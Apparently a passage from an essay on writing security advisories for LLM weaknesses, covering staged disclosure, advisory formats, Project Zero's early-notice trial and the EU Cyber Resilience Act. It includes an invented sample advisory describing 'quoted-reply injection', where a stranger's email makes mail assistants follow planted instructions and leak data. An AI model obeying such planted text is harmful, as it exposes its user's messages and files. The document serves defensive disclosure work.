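The notice should open by naming the weakness and stating which attacks the notice covers and which similar ones it doesn't. LLM researchers have been careless with names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 932 papers on LLM security and found the method behind the 2023 suffix attacks under 29 different names. An administrator who can't tell that two warnings concern the same attack may do the same work twice or ignore both.

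Next, the advisory should list the conditions that make a product vulnerable, in place of a version number. For example, the condition might be that an assistant reads mail from strangers and can send mail without asking. A deployer can check her own product against that condition even if the coordinator has never heard of the product.

Test results should include the model, its settings, the date, and the number of attempts and successes. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which is enough for an attacker who sends thousands of emails. For prompt injection, the tester should count separately how often the model obeyed the planted instruction and how often that caused harm, because many of the best mitigations reduce only the harm.

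An advisory should give separate instructions to developers, deployers and users. There may be nothing users can do about a jailbreak, in which case the advisory should tell them so. If the coordinator is withholding material, the advisory should state what kind, who may request it and how long a reply takes. Otherwise, a developer may assume that the short public description is all anyone has.

When reporting each vendor's repair status, the advisory should separate the vendor's claims from the results of the coordinator's own tests. It should also give a date for the next test, since a vendor can change a hosted model at any time, and an update may undo a mitigation as easily as improve it.

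### A sample advisory

Suppose a coordinator learns in January 2027 that some email assistants treat the quoted text in an incoming message as if their own user had written it. The weakness, products and figures in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | EX-2027-014, second edition, 1 March 2027; replaces the short notice of 25 January |
| Name | Quoted-reply injection, a form of indirect prompt injection |
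| Summary | There is no complete fix. A stranger's email can make some assistants follow the stranger's instructions. Requiring approval before the assistant sends anything greatly limits the damage. |
| Scope | Assistants that read a mailbox and can act on it. Attachments and calendar invitations are outside the scope. |
| Conditions | The assistant reads mail from unknown senders, gives quoted text the same trust as its user's words, and can send mail without approval |
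| Possible harm | Disclosure of any message or file the assistant can read |
| Tests, 15–17 February 2027, 100 attempts per setting | Assistant A, default settings: obeyed 34 times, data left the mailbox 29 times. Assistant A, approval required: obeyed 35 times, no data left. Assistant B, default settings: obeyed 12 times, data left 9 times. |
| Known exploitation | None reported by 28 February |
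| Developers | Treat quoted text as untrusted, whoever appears to have written it; request the test set |
| Deployers | Require approval that shows the recipient and the full message. If the product has no such setting, turn off automatic sending. Check the log of sent mail since 1 January. |
| Users | Turn off automatic sending; read the recipient's address before approving a message |
| Vendor status | A: affected; says it added a filter on 20 February, which the coordinator has not tested. B: affected; no mitigation announced. C: investigating. D: no reply to three messages, status unknown. |
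| Withheld | The test emails. Developers of email assistants, and laboratories testing for them, may request them from the coordinator, who replies within five working days. |
| Next test | 1 June 2027, or within a week of any reported exploitation |
| Credit and contact | The finder, by name if she wishes; the coordinator's reporting address |

A skilled attacker could learn from this notice where to start, so the coordinator would have to judge whether deployers are likely to prevent enough attacks to justify publishing the mechanism. Most of the advice would work just as well for deployers who didn't know about the quoted text.

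### Fitting it into existing formats

Security software can already read much of this information in CSAF, the format CERT/CC uses for its notes. CSAF 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025, according to OASIS (2025), which maintains it. The standard has five categories of remedy: vendor fix, workaround, mitigation, none available and no fix planned. A mitigation may rely on controls outside the product, and someone other than the vendor may write it. A publisher who chooses "none available" should explain why.

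A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a notice of whether a vulnerability affects a product. In CSAF it has four statuses: fixed, known affected, known not affected and under investigation. The publisher must give a reason for every product it calls unaffected and list an action for every affected product, though the action can be "none available".

One permitted reason for calling a product unaffected is that built-in mitigations prevent attackers from using the vulnerability. For LLMs, this reason could mislead readers. A developer whose filter stops 98% of attempts might be tempted to give it, although a patient attacker would still get through. It would be more accurate to list the product as "known affected" and the filter as a mitigation.

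The greater difficulty is that CSAF attaches its statuses to product versions. "Fixed" means that the listed versions contain a fix, but a company can change a hosted assistant without changing its name or version number. The publisher can treat the test date as a version and list "Assistant A, as tested on 17 February 2027", but readers won't know whether the result still holds the next day. CSAF has date fields for remedies and threat assessments, but no dedicated field for a success rate or the date of the next test. The publisher has to put these in free text, which software can't easily sort or compare.

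The next edition, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), would help a little. It adds an "unknown" status for products that nobody is investigating, a standard note for the conditions an attack requires, and the date of the first known exploitation. It also lets publishers enter a planned disclosure date. It was still a draft in February 2026.

CVSS, the severity score, is less useful here. Version 3 had an optional Remediation Level field, but it barely changed the score. With the other optional fields left blank, a flaw that scored 9.0 without a remedy scored 8.8 with a workaround and 8.6 with an official fix. Version 4 dropped the field, so the score no longer reflects whether a fix is available.

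SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which CERT/CC helped develop, produces a decision instead of a score. A deployer considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed her system is, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much harm it could do. She then decides whether to defer action, wait for scheduled maintenance, act sooner than usual or act immediately. She can do this without a version number. The sample advisory can tell her that nobody has reported exploitation and that sending emails in bulk is easy to automate, but only she knows how much her assistant can reach.

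SSVC also helps coordinators decide whether to publish, based on the vendor's cooperation, the state of exploitation and how much a notice would add to public knowledge. This separate decision may be the more useful part for jailbreaks, because a deployer who concludes that she must act immediately may still have to wait for the developer.

### A new class or another variant?

The coordinator also has to decide whether a finding needs its own notice. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from the literature. They sorted the attacks by which of four goals the attacker has and which of six defences the attack gets past.

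They define each defence by its ideal version. A model that perfectly distinguished the authority of its operator, its user and outside material would stop indirect prompt injection. A model that could decode every form of writing would stop requests disguised in cipher. This suggests a test for novelty. If the ideal defence against a known class would also stop a new attack, the attack is a variant of that class.

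By that test, the invented quoted-reply injection is a variant of indirect prompt injection. Most findings would be variants of an existing class, because the scheme has only 24 combinations of target and defence. One of these, disguised requests that bypass safety training, contains 125 of the taxonomy's 507 entries. A single notice for all 125 would be too general to help anyone.

To decide whether a variant needs its own notice, a coordinator can check whether anyone who followed the existing advice now has to do something different. Suppose the variant places the attack in quoted text that looks like the user's own earlier reply. A deployer who already requires approval for every outgoing message can carry on as before. But one who relied on marking strangers' text as untrusted may have left the quoted text unmarked, so she needs a new notice that links back to the general one. If a reworded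 attack requires nothing new from anybody, the coordinator can add a line to the old notice.

Coordinators will sometimes disagree about how to classify an attack. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks for the survey chose the same combination of target and defence 86% of the time. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, its labels matched the first model's on the target 94.5% of the time, but on the full combination only 80.5% of the time. The defence was harder to classify, and the test for novelty depends on the defence.

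### Releasing the notice in stages

The coordinator can first publish a short notice that the weakness exists, then describe the mechanism, and release working examples last, if at all. In the sample case, the coordinator would have used the 25 January notice to tell deployers to require approval for outgoing mail and to expect more details on 1 March. The notice would not have mentioned quoted text.

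Google Project Zero's disclosure FAQ (2019) argues that announcing a vulnerability's existence is usually very different from disclosing its details. All sufficiently complex software has vulnerabilities, so an attacker gains little from hearing that someone has found one in, say, Android's media server. News that a chatbot has a jailbreak would be even less useful, to attackers and to everyone else, so the first notice has to include some advice. It also has to be vague about the mechanism. Kaminsky revealed enough about his DNS flaw that others worked it out in 13 days, so a coordinator should have the second notice ready before publishing the first.

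The case for publishing working examples is weaker for LLMs than for ordinary software. Project Zero defends releasing its test code partly by arguing that each report typically covers one flaw in a chain, so an attacker still has to find the others. A jailbreak prompt, however, can be the whole attack. Project Zero also observes that attackers who rely on other people's discoveries prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws. For LLMs, the last stage of disclosure should therefore usually be to give the examples to people who test or defend products. For a weapons jailbreak, only the developers and a few vetted testers may ever need them.

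### What happened when Project Zero tried early notices

Project Zero began publishing early notices in July 2025 to help companies that build on other companies' products (Willis, 2025). A chip maker may fix a driver long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. If the phone makers know that a report exists, they can ask about it. LLM deployers depend on model developers in much the same way.

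The notice names the product but gives no technical details. Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He acknowledged that it could bring unwelcome attention to a vendor with no other companies downstream, since only that vendor could act on it.

As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public record of the trial, listed 107 flaws reported in 2026. Vendors had resolved 57 of them, 44 were still within the 90-day deadline, and six had passed it unfixed. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

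| Reports whose 90 days had passed | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 104 days, the longest extension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,629 of 1,927 (85%) | 1,867 of 1,927 (97%) |
| Trial, reported in 2025 | 24 of 38 (63%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Trial, reported in 2026 | 37 of 46 (80%) | 40 of 46 (87%) |

The trial counts come from the fix times in the team's tables, including Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, and exclude one report that was marked "N/A" and so has no fix time. They give no sign that early notices made vendors faster, but they don't show that the notices slowed vendors down either, because the numbers are small and the team may have been examining products that are harder to repair.

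The trial mainly aimed to get fixes onto people's devices sooner, but the tables contain very little information about that. For 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026, the date on which the first user's device was protected is "Unknown". The other dates are nearly always the day of the fix, because companies such as Microsoft and Oracle deliver updates directly. One Samsung fix is more informative, because it was ready on 7 October 2025 and reached a Galaxy S24 Ultra three weeks later.

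Project Zero does not seem to have published an evaluation of the trial, or any evidence on whether attackers used the notices. The trial shows that a team can publish such notices routinely for more than a year, but it is weak evidence that the notices help. An LLM coordinator who copies the idea should record from the start when deployers change their settings, although most deployers will have to volunteer that information.

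### When to publish sooner

Exploitation is the clearest reason to publish the mechanism sooner. Google accepts that seven days may be too short for a vendor to patch an exploited flaw, but thinks it should be long enough to publish advice, such as temporarily disabling a service or restricting access to it. For an unfixed class of LLM vulnerability, such advice may be all that is ever available. The coordinator can write the advice when the report arrives and publish it within a day of confirming an attack.

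If somebody leaks the mechanism, the coordinator should publish the second notice the same day, since attackers can already read about it and deployers may not have noticed the leak. A duplicate report is also a reason to publish sooner.

If a vendor refuses to act, Google Project Zero opens its report to the public, labels it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. For a dangerous jailbreak, the coordinator should publish only that the vendor refused to act and that the safeguard fails. Even after a leak, the coordinator should publish working examples only if they are already circulating and defenders need them for testing.

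### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, even if no fix exists. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, so the manufacturer can't postpone it indefinitely by waiting for a complete fix.

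The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This may be the Act's most useful requirement for a class of injection that has no fix.

Whether the Act applies to an LLM flaw depends partly on how the company supplies the product. The Act covers software that people install, and any remote processing the software needs that the manufacturer designed or was responsible for designing. An email program with its maker's own assistant is probably covered. A chatbot used only through a website is less clearly covered, because the Act mostly leaves standalone online services to other EU laws. If an email program relies on another company's hosted model, the program's maker may have to report an attack while the model's developer does not.

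The duty to notify also depends on the kind of attack. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A planted instruction that steals a customer's mail fits this description well. A jailbreak fits less easily, since the attacker is using his own account, although he is breaking the developer's rules. A researcher's good-faith discovery doesn't trigger the Act's duty, so neither Preamble's report in 2022 nor the invented email flaw would have required a notification.

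Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a security update, but this will help little when no update is coming. Their products will also have to be free of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when sold, subject to an assessment of the risks. No manufacturer can currently promise this for an assistant that reads email from strangers. Regulators will presumably have to accept good mitigations instead, but until they say so, manufacturers have a reason to avoid calling prompt injection a vulnerability in their products.

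### Alarm and overload

Some people will object that a notice without a fix only frightens its readers. Willis hoped the industry had come to agree that the existence of a vulnerability is neither surprising nor alarming. Security staff probably do agree, but the US officials who imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 did not.

The objection is weak for the sample advisory, because deployers and users can reduce their risk the same day. It is stronger for a jailbreak, which most readers can do nothing about. Coordinators can still publish the notice where deployers and corporate buyers will find it, without promoting it to the public. Anyone who relies on a safeguard to keep a product legal or safe needs to know that it can fail.

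The other objection is that readers will receive far too many notices. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 attacks over just over three years, or roughly two a day, which is more warnings than anyone would read. About 18% of newly reported attacks seemed to add something to the taxonomy, but issuing a notice for each of those would still mean more than two a week. Coordinators should reserve new notices for findings that change what some readers should do, and put the rest into updates.

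The conditions field also lets a company whose assistant can't send mail discard the sample advisory after reading one row. Coordinators need to retire old notices too, and could use the date of each re-test to decide which ones. The CSAF draft has document types for notices that a publisher has withdrawn or replaced.
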